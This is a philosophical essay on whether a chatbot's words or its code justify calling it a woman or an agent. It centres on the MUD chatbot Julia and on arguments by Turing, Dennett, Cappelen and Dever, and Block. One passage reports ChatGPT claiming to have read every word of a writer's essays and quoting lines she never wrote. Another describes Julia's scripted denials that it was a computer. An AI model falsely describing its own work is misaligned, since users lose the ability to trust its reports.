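# Judging a chatbot's gender and agency from its words or from its code

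## Julia, a chat program that said it was a woman

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, typed or spoken. Programmers have written chatbots since the 1960s, and many are given a gender. Siri, Alexa and Cortana, the voice assistants of Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, have all had female names and women's voices at one time or another, as Roach notes in *A collective biography of chatbots, past and present*. English speakers have to pick a pronoun when they talk about such a program, and most also end up talking about what it wants or is trying to do. Philosophers, computer scientists and theorists of gender disagree about whether anything could justify speaking this way. Much of their disagreement is about whether the program's words are enough evidence or whether someone has to look at how the program works.

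In 1950, before there were any talking machines, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game of written questions and answers. Roach recounts that Turing started from a parlour game in which a player tries to guess the sex of an unseen person from typed replies. Turing then put a machine into the game, and the player had to tell human from machine. People now call any contest of that sort a Turing test.

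### The program and its setting

Julia, a chatbot of the early 1990s, ran in muds. A mud (originally short for Multi-User Dungeon) is a program that many people connect to at once over a network to share a world made entirely of text. Pavel Curtis, who ran a mud called LambdaMOO on his workstation at the research centre Xerox PARC, describes this world in *Mudding* as a database of rooms, exits and objects. Each player sees only what is in the same room. When a player named Munchkin types a sentence after the command "say", everyone else in the room sees a line beginning "Munchkin says". Other commands let players gesture, whisper privately and send messages to players elsewhere.

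The early muds were adventure games. In 1989 James Aspnes, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, took out the monsters and magic swords to see what would happen. In the resulting game, TinyMUD, players spent their time extending the world together (Bruckman, 1993, *Gender Swapping on the Internet*). By April 1993 there were 276 publicly announced muds of all kinds.

Michael Mauldin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, wrote Julia for TinyMUD. He told *Time* magazine that he built it in 1990 as a kind of Turing test, hoping that people would mistake it for another person. *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (1993), by Leonard Foner of the MIT Media Laboratory, gives the fullest description of the program and quotes long stretches of conversation with it. Foner also quotes a message from Mauldin, who wrote that he had been developing the family of programs to which Julia belonged since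 25 November 1989 and that Julia had been on the network since 8 January 1990.

Julia ran on a workstation in Pittsburgh and connected to a mud as a human player did. Other players saw a named character that spoke, gestured and walked from room to room. Foner thought much of Julia's success came from this setting, since people in a mud expect other people to appear as a stream of text.

Julia was also useful. It kept a map of the rooms and gave directions on request, carried messages to players who were offline, repeated things players had said, handed out small sums of the mud's money and played the card game Hearts. On one mud it reported having visited 1,605 rooms and holding 144 messages for 98 players. It also guessed players' sex from their names. Foner, who was new to muds, relied on Julia to find his way around, and once stayed away from a mud because Julia was offline. His friend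 Linda Julien, a programmer who knew that Julia was a program, told him during one of its absences that she really missed "her".

Mauldin entered Julia in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges converse with programs and hidden people and try to tell which are which. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, reported on the first contest and argued that it had no clear purpose and that the technology was not ready for it. Because Julia was a competitor, Mauldin kept its source code private. Outsiders could read the code of Colin, the basic program of the same family, and Mauldin estimated that 85 per cent of Julia's code was the same. Most people who met Julia formed their opinion of it from conversation, without reading either program's code.

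Julia moved to the Web in 1994. By then it was becoming a standard example, and it has remained one largely because of Foner's paper. Foner notes on the web page *Entertaining Agents* that chapters in Sherry Turkle's *Life on the Screen* and Janet Murray's *Hamlet on the Holodeck* draw on the paper.

### "What sex are you?"

In one session, Foner asked Julia a series of personal questions. It described its hair and eyes and gave a height and an age, though its body and age varied from one occasion to another. He then asked "julia, what sex are you?" six times in a row. Julia replied "Can't you tell?", "Don't you know?", "I'm female", "I am clearly female", "I am female" and "I'm a woman", in that order.

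Foner says exchanges like this one led him to write "she" instead of "it". He asks, "What else should one do with a program that insists on this so strongly?" In a footnote, he adds that he does not usually anthropomorphize programs and that Julia is an exception.

"Insists" overstates what happened, since Julia was only replying each of the six times Foner asked. Foner notes that Julia's replies to a repeated question varied partly at random. When he asked four times for the value of pi, the answers ranged from "Uh... 3?" to several hundred digits. Julia's shift from coyness to a flat statement reads like a person losing patience, but it may have been chance. Still, once Julia gave a definite answer, it never changed, and Foner was responding to that consistency.

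Foner offers an exchange about PMS as another reason why the program "perhaps deserves" to be called by a gendered pronoun. Robyn Kozierok, a graduate student in his group who knew from him that Julia was a program, asked it how it was feeling. It replied, "Terrible." She asked why, and it replied, "I have PMS today." Two hours later, in a crowded room, she tried to find out whether Julia would admit to being a machine. When she asked whether it was a computer, it displayed a line saying that Julia was offended by the suggestion. When she asked whether it was a woman, it replied, "I am female", and when she asked again whether it was human, it replied, "Not when I'm having my period, Robyn." Foner reports that such remarks appeared on about two days a month.

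Julia's femininity went beyond a stock answer to one question. Foner writes that a large part of the code detected and deflected sexual advances, which a character with a female name received constantly. Mauldin wrote all of this, so Julia's complaints, moods and put-downs were a programmer's idea of how a woman in a mud might talk, intended for an audience of mostly young men.

Mauldin himself seems not to have had a settled view on calling Julia "she". In the message that Foner quotes, he puts the pronoun in quotation marks when he writes that "She" had competed in the previous year's contest. A few sentences later he drops them, explaining that "she is designed to be helpful".

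### What the pronoun does and does not settle

Foner's question about what else one should do combines several questions whose answers need different kinds of support.

Muds had their own customs for choosing a convenient pronoun. Curtis explains that a new player began as neuter, and the mud's automatic messages referred to that player as "it". The player could then choose to be male, female or plural, or pick one of several invented sets of pronouns, such as "e", "em" and "eir". Bruckman describes gender in a mud as a property that a player can reset with a line of code, "one bit in a data structure". By that standard, "she" is correct for any character whose owner has chosen it, so calling Julia "she" needed no more justification than using its name.

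But nobody in a mud thought that the gender setting disclosed the player's own gender. Men often played female characters, and Curtis found that many women chose male or neuter pronouns to escape harassment and unwanted special treatment. Players who presented themselves as female often faced demands to prove it, but as far as Curtis knew, players who presented themselves as male hardly ever did. Since a player's pronoun could differ from the player's gender, the ease of calling Julia "she" cannot show that Julia had a gender. Roach argues that giving service programs female names and manners reinforces the stereotype of women as obliging assistants. Someone who accepts that argument has a practical reason to prefer "it", whether or not the program has a gender.

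Whether Julia had a gender depends on what gender is. If gender is bodily sex, Julia had none, because it had no body and the frizzy blond hair in its description was only text. Many people today use "gender" to mean gender identity, a person's own sense of their gender, and then the question is whether Julia had a sense of anything. Others define gender by how someone acts and how other people respond, and *Rising up from the MUD* (Zdenek, 1999) takes this kind of view of talking programs. It describes gender differences as entering a program through its database of gendered utterances and its model of conversation. People then reinforce and renegotiate those differences by talking about why and how the program is gendered. On this account, Foner's remark about "she" would be part of that process.

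Agency, in its plainest sense, is the capacity to act on one's own aims, and it is separate from gender. The heroine of a novel has a gender but cannot act because she does not exist, while a company, on most accounts, pursues aims but has no gender. Foner held that Julia was an agent, using a list of criteria for useful software that begins with autonomy. He did not, and could not, base this on Julia's being female. Someone might reasonably agree that Julia was an agent but reject calling it "she", or the reverse.

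### Two ways of looking and two kinds of claim

Evidence for these attributions, meaning statements that a system has some property such as a gender or an aim, can be sought in two places. Output inspection means judging a system only by what it says and does. Code inspection means judging it by whatever produces its outputs, such as its source code or its stored replies. Kozierok used output inspection when questioning Julia in a crowded room. Foner did a good deal of that too, but he had also read Colin's code and could show that Colin, and by extension Julia, worked by matching typed input against a list of patterns.

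Curtis notes that muds had no commands for discovering who another player really was, so players could judge one another only by what they wrote. If other players challenged a woman to prove her sex, she could only offer more words. Julia was a program, so somebody could, at least in principle, inspect its code.

Whether looking at the code should change anyone's mind depends on the kind of claim being made. An evidential claim treats behaviour as a sign of some property that could still be absent. For example, a man who yawns all through dinner is probably tired, but he may be bored or hinting that his guests should leave. Yawning is evidence of tiredness but isn't part of what tiredness is, so further facts about him can overturn the conclusion.

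To make a constitutive claim is to say that having a property consists in behaving a certain way. For example, a woman who arrives on time for every appointment, year after year, is punctual, and nothing more is needed to establish that she is. If she does it because she fears her employer, that explains her punctuality but does not cast doubt on it.

Julia's "I'm female" can be interpreted under either the evidential or the constitutive claim. Under the evidential claim, the reply is a sign of a further fact about Julia, and inspecting the code could show that this fact is missing. Under the constitutive claim, being a woman, in the sense that matters, is just talking and acting as a woman does, consistently and across many situations. The code can then only help predict how Julia would have behaved in conversations that nobody had with it.

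This last use of code matters because a transcript covers a small part of what a system can do, and often someone has selected it. Foner, for example, printed the exchanges that he found most telling. Six replies in a row don't establish how a program usually behaves, just as three prompt arrivals don't show that a person is punctual. Even people who judge by conduct alone need to know how much of it they have seen.

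A person can also make a constitutive claim about one property and an evidential claim about another. They might hold that being an agent consists in behaving purposefully, but that being a woman does not consist in behaving in any particular way.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

Julia was a scripted chatbot, a kind of program that descends from ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT announced in 1966. In its best-known script, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. As Roach summarizes, it used keyword triggers, simple rules for transforming sentences, and a procedure for when it found no keyword. If the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here," the program finds the keyword "my", applies a rule that changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and prints "Your boyfriend made you come here." If it finds no keyword, it prints a reply that would suit almost any remark. Later scripted programs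 had far more material but worked on the same principle. In A.L.I.C.E., which Richard Wallace developed from 1995, the program's "personality" is a set of files that pair patterns with responses, as Wallace explains in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*. When a scripted chatbot replies that it is female, a person has written that sentence, or a template for it, and a reader who has the files can find the line.

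A language model, the kind of system behind most current chatbots, has no such line. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next. The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, building the reply piece by piece. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, set by training. Training runs the network on an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the words that really came next receive a higher probability. Developers then train the network further, on examples and ratings of good replies, until it answers questions in the way they want. They usually also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before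 the user's first message and that the user does not normally see.

Scripted programs and language models both present a persona, meaning a character with a name, a manner and perhaps a gender. In a scripted program, the script sets the persona. In a language model, it comes from training, the system prompt or both, and it is very easy to change. If the system prompt begins by describing the model as Julia, a woman who lives in Pittsburgh, a model that follows its instructions will answer Foner's question much as Julia did. If "woman" is replaced with "man", the answer will change even though the model's weights have not.

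Inspecting a scripted chatbot's code means reading what a programmer wrote. A language model's source code is fairly short and contains nothing about anyone's sex, so an inspector has to read the system prompt, if the developer will share it, and study the weights and the network's activity while it produces a reply.

People who have thought about such cases mostly take one of three positions. Some think conduct is enough, so a program that behaves as a woman or an agent would, across a wide enough range of situations, has as good a claim to the description as anyone. Others think it matters how the words are produced, because the same sentence can come from a process that supports the description or from one that doesn't. A third group, concerned specifically with gender, thinks that gender consists in what someone repeatedly does and how other people take it, and that there was never an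 inner fact that Julia's words could have described.

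## The view that conduct is enough

Nobody can look directly into another person's mind. A teacher decides that a pupil understands fractions by watching the pupil work with them, and a guest can usually tell from a host's remarks that the host wants the guest to leave. People who hold that conduct is enough think observers should judge a chatbot the same way. They argue that anyone who demands more of the chatbot is applying a standard no human could meet.

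### Turing's test and the polite convention

The argument goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing replaced this question with a game, because answering it from the normal use of the words "machine" and "think" would make it a matter for an opinion poll. In the standard version of the game, judges exchange typed messages with the machine and a hidden person, and the machine succeeds if, over many rounds, the judges do no better than chance at telling which is which. Turing predicted only that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questions.

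Turing considered an objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By that standard, nobody can be sure that other people think either. Instead of constantly arguing about this, people adopt what Turing called the "polite convention" that everyone thinks. He expected most people who raised Jefferson's objection to abandon it rather than accept that they could know no mind but their own.

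Turing also described the kind of conduct that should impress a doubter. Suppose a machine has written a sonnet, and an examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers use oral examinations like this to find out whether a student has understood something or merely learned it "parrot fashion".

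Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that people who use language models are mostly giving them this sort of examination, often without realizing it. How much they learn depends on how they question the model, and Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". Someone who asks a model a question and accepts the answer has had a friendly conversation. That person has judged the model to pass, but an expert looking for weaknesses might have failed it.

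The polite convention supports less than people sometimes claim. It is a rule about whom to credit with thought, not a claim that thinking consists in talking sensibly, and Turing said plainly that he still found consciousness mysterious. An opponent can also point out that people have more than conduct to go on when they judge each other. Each person knows from the inside that they think, and other people have the same kind of brain and a similar upbringing, while a program has neither. Turing's reply works well against someone who demands certainty, but less well against someone who says only that the evidence is thinner for a machine than for a neighbour.

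### Dummett's robot

Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher of language, held that a speaker who knows what a word means must be able to show this in using it. Children learn words from the way other people use them. If some part of understanding could never show up in use, no child could pick it up and no listener could tell whether a speaker had it, so it could play no part in communication. Dummett concluded that a robot that behaves like a speaker has as much right as a human being to be credited with knowing the language.

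"Behaves as a speaker does" is a demanding standard. Someone who knows the word "bread" can recognize bread, fetch it when asked, correct a person who applies the word to cheese, and explain why a cracker is a doubtful case. Julia fell far short of this with "female". It gave the right sort of reply to a question about its sex, but a player who asked what followed from that reply would soon have asked something Mauldin had not prepared for.

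Even a robot that met Dummett's standard would have shown only that it knew a language. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that producing meaningful language requires little. They hold that when the language model Claude produces the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary English meaning and is true, and we need not assume that Claude has beliefs or intentions. On their view, Julia's "I'm female" was also meaningful, which is why it makes sense to ask whether it was false. An argument from a chatbot's conduct to its aims and beliefs therefore needs more than the fact that its words make sense.

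### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett tried to supply that something more by distinguishing three ways of predicting what a thing will do. A person taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. A person taking the design stance assumes the thing will work as its designer meant it to, which is how most people predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven. A person taking the intentional stance treats the thing as having beliefs and desires and expects it to act sensibly on them.

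A person playing against a chess program can use this method. The player treats the program as rational and works out what it ought to believe given the information it has, for example that a bishop is attacking its queen. The player then works out what it ought to want, which is to win and therefore, usually, to keep the queen. From those beliefs and desires, the player predicts that the program will move the queen or block the attack with another piece. The player doesn't need to know the code, and the same method works on a program with completely different code.

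In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on why people treat AI systems as human, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) interpret the stance as just a convenient way of talking. They call it a practical strategy that assumes nothing about the real nature of the system. But Dennett made a constitutive claim in his 1981 essay "True Believers". He maintained that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in rich detail.

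Dennett called such descriptions true because he thought they describe patterns that exist whether or not anyone notices them. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every movement of a human body without ever thinking of it as having a mind. They watch a stockbroker order some shares. The broker could have placed the order by telephone or by letter, with any of countless different movements of the fingers and lips, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The Martians can predict the movements the broker actually makes, but they miss what these have in common with all the other ways of placing the order. Dennett thought that talk of what the broker believes and wants describes this shared pattern.

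The same test counts against calling everything a believer. A person could say that a lectern wants to stay in the middle of the room and believes it is already there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but anyone who knows that heavy furniture stays put could predict the same thing. In contrast, a player who stops describing a good chess program as having wants and beliefs loses most of the ability to predict its moves.

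*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes a similar view of current systems, arguing that a description of their low-level algorithms alone would fail to capture what they can do. It also discusses the objection that talk of agents is only a useful heuristic for mechanical devices. But it defines a belief as a representation of how the world is, and a desire as a representation of a goal or a ranking of possible outcomes. Anyone who accepts these definitions has a reason to look inside the system for such representations, whereas on Dennett's account it is enough to predict the system's conduct.

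### What questioning can prove

Dummett and Dennett both rely on how a system would behave across a wide range of situations, but any actual conversation covers very few of them. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to address this problem with an idea from computer science.

An ordinary mathematical proof is a text that anyone can check. In an interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985, one party (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) by answering questions that the prover could not have predicted. The verifier still has a small chance of being wrong, but can calculate that chance.

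Shieber's example uses graphs, which here are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if one can be turned into the other by moving the dots around without breaking or adding any lines. This can be extremely hard to determine for graphs with thousands of dots. Suppose the prover claims to know that two such graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one at random, scrambles the positions of its dots, and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the claim is true, the scrambled graph matches only one of the originals, and a prover with enough computing power can always say which. If the claim is false, the scrambled graph matches both, and the prover can only guess. A prover who guesses has a one in two chance of passing each round, so the chance of passing k rounds is one in 2^k, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

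Shieber treats this as an analogy and does not claim that a Turing test is an interactive proof in the mathematical sense. He imagines a dartboard that is part red and part black. If someone throws darts at random and three quarters land on red, the board is probably mostly red, and more darts make this conclusion safer. The board stands for every possible line of questioning, and the red part for those that the program would handle sensibly. Shieber proposes, for the sake of argument, that a program has a general capacity for conversation if more than half of the board is red. The judge tries k lines of questioning at random and passes the program if it handles more than three quarters of them sensibly.

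The chance that a program without the capacity will pass is then less than e^(−k/16). With 100 trials this is about one in 500, and with 1,000 it is about one in 10^27. (For 300 trials Shieber gives one in ten billion, but the formula gives about one in 140 million.) The argument also works with other thresholds. If L is the share of the board that counts as a capacity and S is the higher share that the judge demands, the chance of error is below e^(−ck), where c = (S − L)²/(2(1 − L)). Moving S and L closer together only increases the number of trials the judge needs.

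None of this is a deductive proof, since a monkey at a typewriter could type a thousand sensible replies by chance. Shieber argues that this is too unlikely to worry about, and he uses the same reasoning against Ned Block's imaginary machine that has a stored reply for every possible conversation.

The calculation depends on the questions being random, and most conversation is far from random. When Foner asked Julia its sex six times, he was asking nearly the same question each time. Users of a chatbot tend to ask similar things, and its developers prepare for them. Shieber points out that a judge who adapts each question to the earlier answers may do better than one who picks questions at random. That applies to a judge who is looking for weaknesses, as in Rapaport's aggressive probing, and much less to someone having a chat.

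Interactive proofs are also limited because they convince only the person who asked the questions. A written record of the graph procedure proves nothing to a third party, because two people could produce an identical one by agreeing on the answers beforehand. Similarly, someone who knows which topics a program handles well can produce an impressive transcript by sticking to them, which people in the field call a "cooked demo". Foner knew how he had chosen his questions, so his conversations with Julia gave him better evidence than they give his readers.

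Even the judge may be wrong about what has the capacity. Block described a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Each grandmaster faces brilliant play, but it comes from the other grandmaster. Similarly, a program could do well in Shieber's test by secretly forwarding every question to a person. The judge would have excellent evidence that something on the other end had the capacity, but would not know what.

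### Starting from what the program visibly does

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue from ChatGPT's conduct that it is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, plans and actions. They call this the Whole Hog Thesis. They leave consciousness out of the book, and they say their conclusions do not depend on the details of how ChatGPT works inside.

Cappelen and Dever begin with what anyone can observe. If a person asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris". It also makes suggestions, tells jokes and corrects its mistakes. They think investigation should start from such observations rather than wait for a theory of understanding. Biologists studied frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. Similarly, people find out whether a woman named Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers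 talk to her.

From this start they move through a series of conditionals:

- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them.
- Answering a question is a speech act, and a speech act is an action.
- Anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has the goal of carrying them out.
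- Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit the questions, can reason.

A person who grants that ChatGPT answered the question about Paris is therefore under pressure to grant it knowledge, belief, intention and reasoning as well. Cappelen and Dever treat each step as an inference from evidence, not as a claim that these things consist in behaving a certain way. It is like concluding that Jones is the murderer after finding him over the body with a knife. Jones might be innocent, but that possibility alone is no reason to let him go. They are likewise untroubled by thought experiments about mindless systems that behave exactly like people, because such cases show only the familiar point that evidence can mislead.

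They reject the reply that a language model is "just autocomplete" or "just" predicts the next word. In their view, it adds "just" to a true description of the technology without argument. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but nobody would infer that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is still worth a hundred dollars.

A more careful sceptic could claim that next-word prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever answer that "everything" either includes understanding, in which case the sceptic has conceded the point, or leaves it out, in which case the sceptic has assumed what was in dispute. This answer is too quick, because both sides agree that the model produces certain strings of words, and the sceptic can argue that prediction without understanding is the best explanation of those strings. Shieber recounts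 a similar dispute from the 1970s. James Moor had argued that passing a Turing test would be good evidence of thought. A critic named Stalker answered that "the machine is following a computational procedure" was the better explanation, and Moor replied that intelligence was at least as good. Cappelen and Dever's stronger reply is that, as far as they know, nobody has worked out the purely statistical explanation for all of the relevant behaviour.

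### Testing the chain

One objection to the chain targets the step from answering to acting. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) argues that language models can't make assertions. To assert something, in Almotahari's sense, is to pass on knowledge by giving one's word as a partner in a shared inquiry. This takes "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. In a joint activity, people who receive this respect owe it in return, and those who accept it without returning it are mooching. Almotahari holds that nobody owes this respect to a language model, so models do not have it for their users and can't assert anything. People may still learn from a model, much as they learn the time from a reliable clock.

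This objection has limited force, because Almotahari uses "assertion" for a demanding kind of speech. An answer could still be an action with a goal even if it falls short of giving one's word. Cappelen and Dever could also reverse the argument and say that if a model really does take account of what its users want, those users owe it something.

The first step in the chain, that ChatGPT understands questions, is weaker. Cappelen and Dever answer doubts about it by saying that people are excellent detectors of minds, and that a great many people, after long use, judge that language models understand. They put the reliability of human judgments about minds at "well over 99%". People hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object.

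But a high overall success rate doesn't show that someone judges unusual cases well. Someone who judged 9,900 people, dogs and refrigerators correctly and then got 100 talking programs wrong would still be right 99 per cent of the time. Until recently nearly everything that could hold a conversation was a person, so detecting people worked as well as detecting minds. Cappelen and Dever raise this worry in a footnote and concede that, if people detect minds this way, we should not expect them to be reliable about minds that don't belong to people. They reply that people don't seem to rely on outward form, since they readily attribute thoughts to very strange creatures in fiction. That shows only that people are willing to attribute minds. Fiction can't test whether they do so accurately, because the author decides which creatures think.

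ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, is the obvious counterexample. Cappelen and Dever say that it fooled people briefly if at all, while people's impression of language models has survived far longer conversations. Freire and colleagues object that better performance might simply produce a stronger illusion. Cappelen and Dever also say that ELIZA "merely" produced canned outputs by simple algorithms, but this appeals to the code and has the same form as the "just autocomplete" argument they reject. They could drop this point and rely only on how quickly ELIZA breaks down in conversation. Their judgment that ELIZA had no mind would then rest on the same conversational test it is meant to support, with no independent check.

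They also argue that people mean what they say about language models. A man who complains that his refrigerator is angry will take it back if someone asks whether refrigerators get angry. A woman who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and describe the directions. This contrast shows only that she is sincere. Foner also defended his choice of "she", when he might have dropped it, by pointing to Julia's replies. His firmness is little reason to think that Julia was a woman.

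A conversation that Stone and Stojnić discuss shows how an observation of a chatbot's conduct can be wrong. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help her choose which to send to a literary agent. It praised the first as "a stunning piece". When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines that she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays. One of Cappelen and Dever's opening observations is that ChatGPT will read over a user's work and suggest improvements, and at first it appeared to be doing this for Guinzburg. She discovered the problem without seeing any code, by comparing the quotations with her own essays and asking more questions. ChatGPT's conduct misled her over a few messages, but observing more of it allowed her to correct the mistake.

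Cappelen and Dever would add that mistakes like ChatGPT's don't show that it has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. This is fair, and their argument still has some force, because long and varied experience of a system that answers well is a reason to credit it with understanding. But their figure of 99 per cent doesn't measure how strong that reason is, because it comes almost entirely from easy cases.

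### From capacities to gender

Shieber uses two examples to explain why people disagree about the Turing test. If Peter coughs and stays in bed, his friend Victoria can sensibly say that he is faking a cold to get out of school, because a cold is caused by a hidden germ that Peter may not have. But if Pietro has been chatting for an hour in perfect Italian, Victoria can't sensibly say that he is faking fluency to win a scholarship, because being fluent means speaking Italian that well.

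Giving directions, like fluency, can be judged from conduct alone. Foner found his way around the MUD with Julia's help, so Julia could give directions, and nothing in its code could have shown otherwise. The same is probably true of answering questions, at least if "answering" only means supplying what the questioner wanted to know. If Dennett is right, having aims can also be judged this way.

Gender is much harder to treat this way. A judge who uses Shieber's procedure to test for a capacity for conversation can mark each reply as sensible or not. If the judge instead wants to find out whether a hidden speaker is a woman, there is no correct reply for a woman to give. The judge has to mark each reply by whether it sounds like something a woman would write, which depends on the judge's ideas about women. Even if all judges agreed on the marks, a thousand successful rounds would prove only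 that the speaker could write as they expect a woman to write. Many male novelists can do that, and so could some of the men who played female characters in muds. The parlour game that Turing started from would be pointless if men couldn't do it.

Turing's argument about other minds does not apply to gender either. Someone who refuses to accept that a machine thinks because nobody else can feel its thoughts must also doubt that other people think. But someone can deny that Julia was a woman for a different reason, such as that it had no body and no life outside the MUD, and still believe what women say about themselves.

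Cappelen and Dever's chain also has no step that leads from saying one is something to being it. They accept that language models are presumably never literally hungry, since hunger depends on a biology the models lack, though any of them can produce the words "I'm hungry". Julia's "I have PMS today" fails for the same reason, and so does "I'm female" if it refers to a body. If it refers to gender identity, a defender of the Whole Hog Thesis could argue that a system with beliefs might have some about its own gender. The defender would then need a reason to think this particular reply expresses a belief, since a programmer or a system prompt may have supplied it.

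A chatbot's conduct could settle whether it is a woman only if being a woman consisted in acting as one and being treated as one. Some theorists of gender argue for that view, but Turing, Dummett and Dennett do not.

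## The view that it matters how the words are produced

Dummett was willing to credit his robot with knowing a language even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different from a person's. The American philosopher Ned Block quotes this remark in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) and argues that the mechanisms can matter. He defines psychologism as the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically, and would have done so whatever people had said to them, yet one could be intelligent and the other not intelligent at all.

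"Intelligent" here means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. If Block is right, even a complete list of what Julia would have said in every possible conversation would not settle whether Julia ever thought anything.

### A definition without a judge

Block starts by building the best version he can of the view he wants to refute. In the crudest version, being intelligent means passing Turing's test. This makes the test infallible by definition, so nobody could sensibly ask whether a program that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed had just been unlucky. In a better version, being intelligent means having a disposition to pass, so a system that would pass if tested is intelligent even if nobody tests it, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody drops it.

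This still leaves too much to the judges. They might reject an intelligent machine because its style of thought was odd, or accept a stupid one because they were easily impressed. ELIZA was only about two hundred lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block thinks it is silly to let whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible people are. He therefore drops the judges and supposes that somebody has defined a "sensible" reply without relying on the idea of intelligence. He doubts that anyone could do this, but grants it to his opponents.

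Philosophers already had objections to defining mental states as dispositions to behave. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had pointed out that a man who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if he knows what it is and has no stronger wish, such as to avoid owing a favour. What he is disposed to do depends on his other beliefs and desires, so a definition of wanting has to mention those too. A paralysed person can also be in pain and do nothing, and Hilary Putnam had imagined people who feel pain but have no tendency to show it, as well as perfect actors who show every sign of a pain they don't feel.

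Block accepts these objections for pain and desire, but thinks they are only half effective against the definition of intelligence. They show that something can be intelligent without being disposed to act intelligently, as when a clever prisoner plays dumb, but not that something could be disposed to act intelligently without being intelligent. People can fake a headache, but it is hard to see how a thing with no intelligence could fake intelligence perfectly on every subject.

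The remaining objections also fail if the definition speaks of a capacity instead of a disposition. A capacity is what a system can do when certain internal conditions hold, such as wanting to do it and having muscles that work. The prisoner and the paralysed person both keep the capacity to reply sensibly, although neither is using it. Block therefore defines intelligence, or more exactly conversational intelligence, as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli. A strict behaviourist might complain that this concedes too much, since it refers to internal conditions. Block doesn't mind, because he intends to show that the definition fails even with this concession.

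### The Aunt Bertha machine

English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is also finite, though enormous. Some of these strings read as conversations in which everything the second speaker says is sensible. Block imagines a large, clever team with a very large grant listing all of these conversations and recording them on tape.

The machine that uses the tape is very simple. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. In another version, the programmers store a branching tree that has one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. Either machine can reply sensibly to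 anything for an hour, so it is intelligent according to the definition, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Block worked the idea out in full, but Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched it in 1956, as Shieber (2006) points out in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*

To be convincing, the replies that the programmers store have to come from a definite personality with a definite history. Block suggests that the team might answer as his Aunt Bertha would if her nephew sat her at a teletype and asked her silly questions. The machine would therefore present a gender at least as consistently as Julia did. If a judge asked its sex six times, it would answer each time that it was a woman, and whatever it said about its girlhood would be consistent with that. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could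 Pass The Turing Test*, notes that different branches of the tree could hold different personalities. The same machine might then present as a woman in one conversation and a man in another, depending on the judge's opening sentence, but it would keep to one gender within each conversation.

Block does not apply his verdict to every program, even though people write them all. He says programmers could give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, and what it then worked out would be its own achievement, just as a daughter's intelligence is her own even if her parents worked hard to produce it. McDermott, who rejects Block's conclusion, agrees with him here, and adds that a game-playing program can find a forced win that its programmer could never have seen. The Aunt Bertha machine never does anything like that. If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that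 pun for that exact point in the conversation.

### Echoes of someone else

Critics could reply that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". People normally call something intelligent because of what it can do, and he has added a condition about its insides. Block answers with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters by relaying each one's moves to the other, a method he got from a comic book. Jones moves second against one grandmaster and first against the other, so he always has a move to copy. Spectators who took him for a genius will change their minds when they learn how he did it, and they won't feel that they have started using "genius" in a new sense. Block concludes that a performance is misleading about the performer's intelligence to the extent that it merely echoes someone else's.

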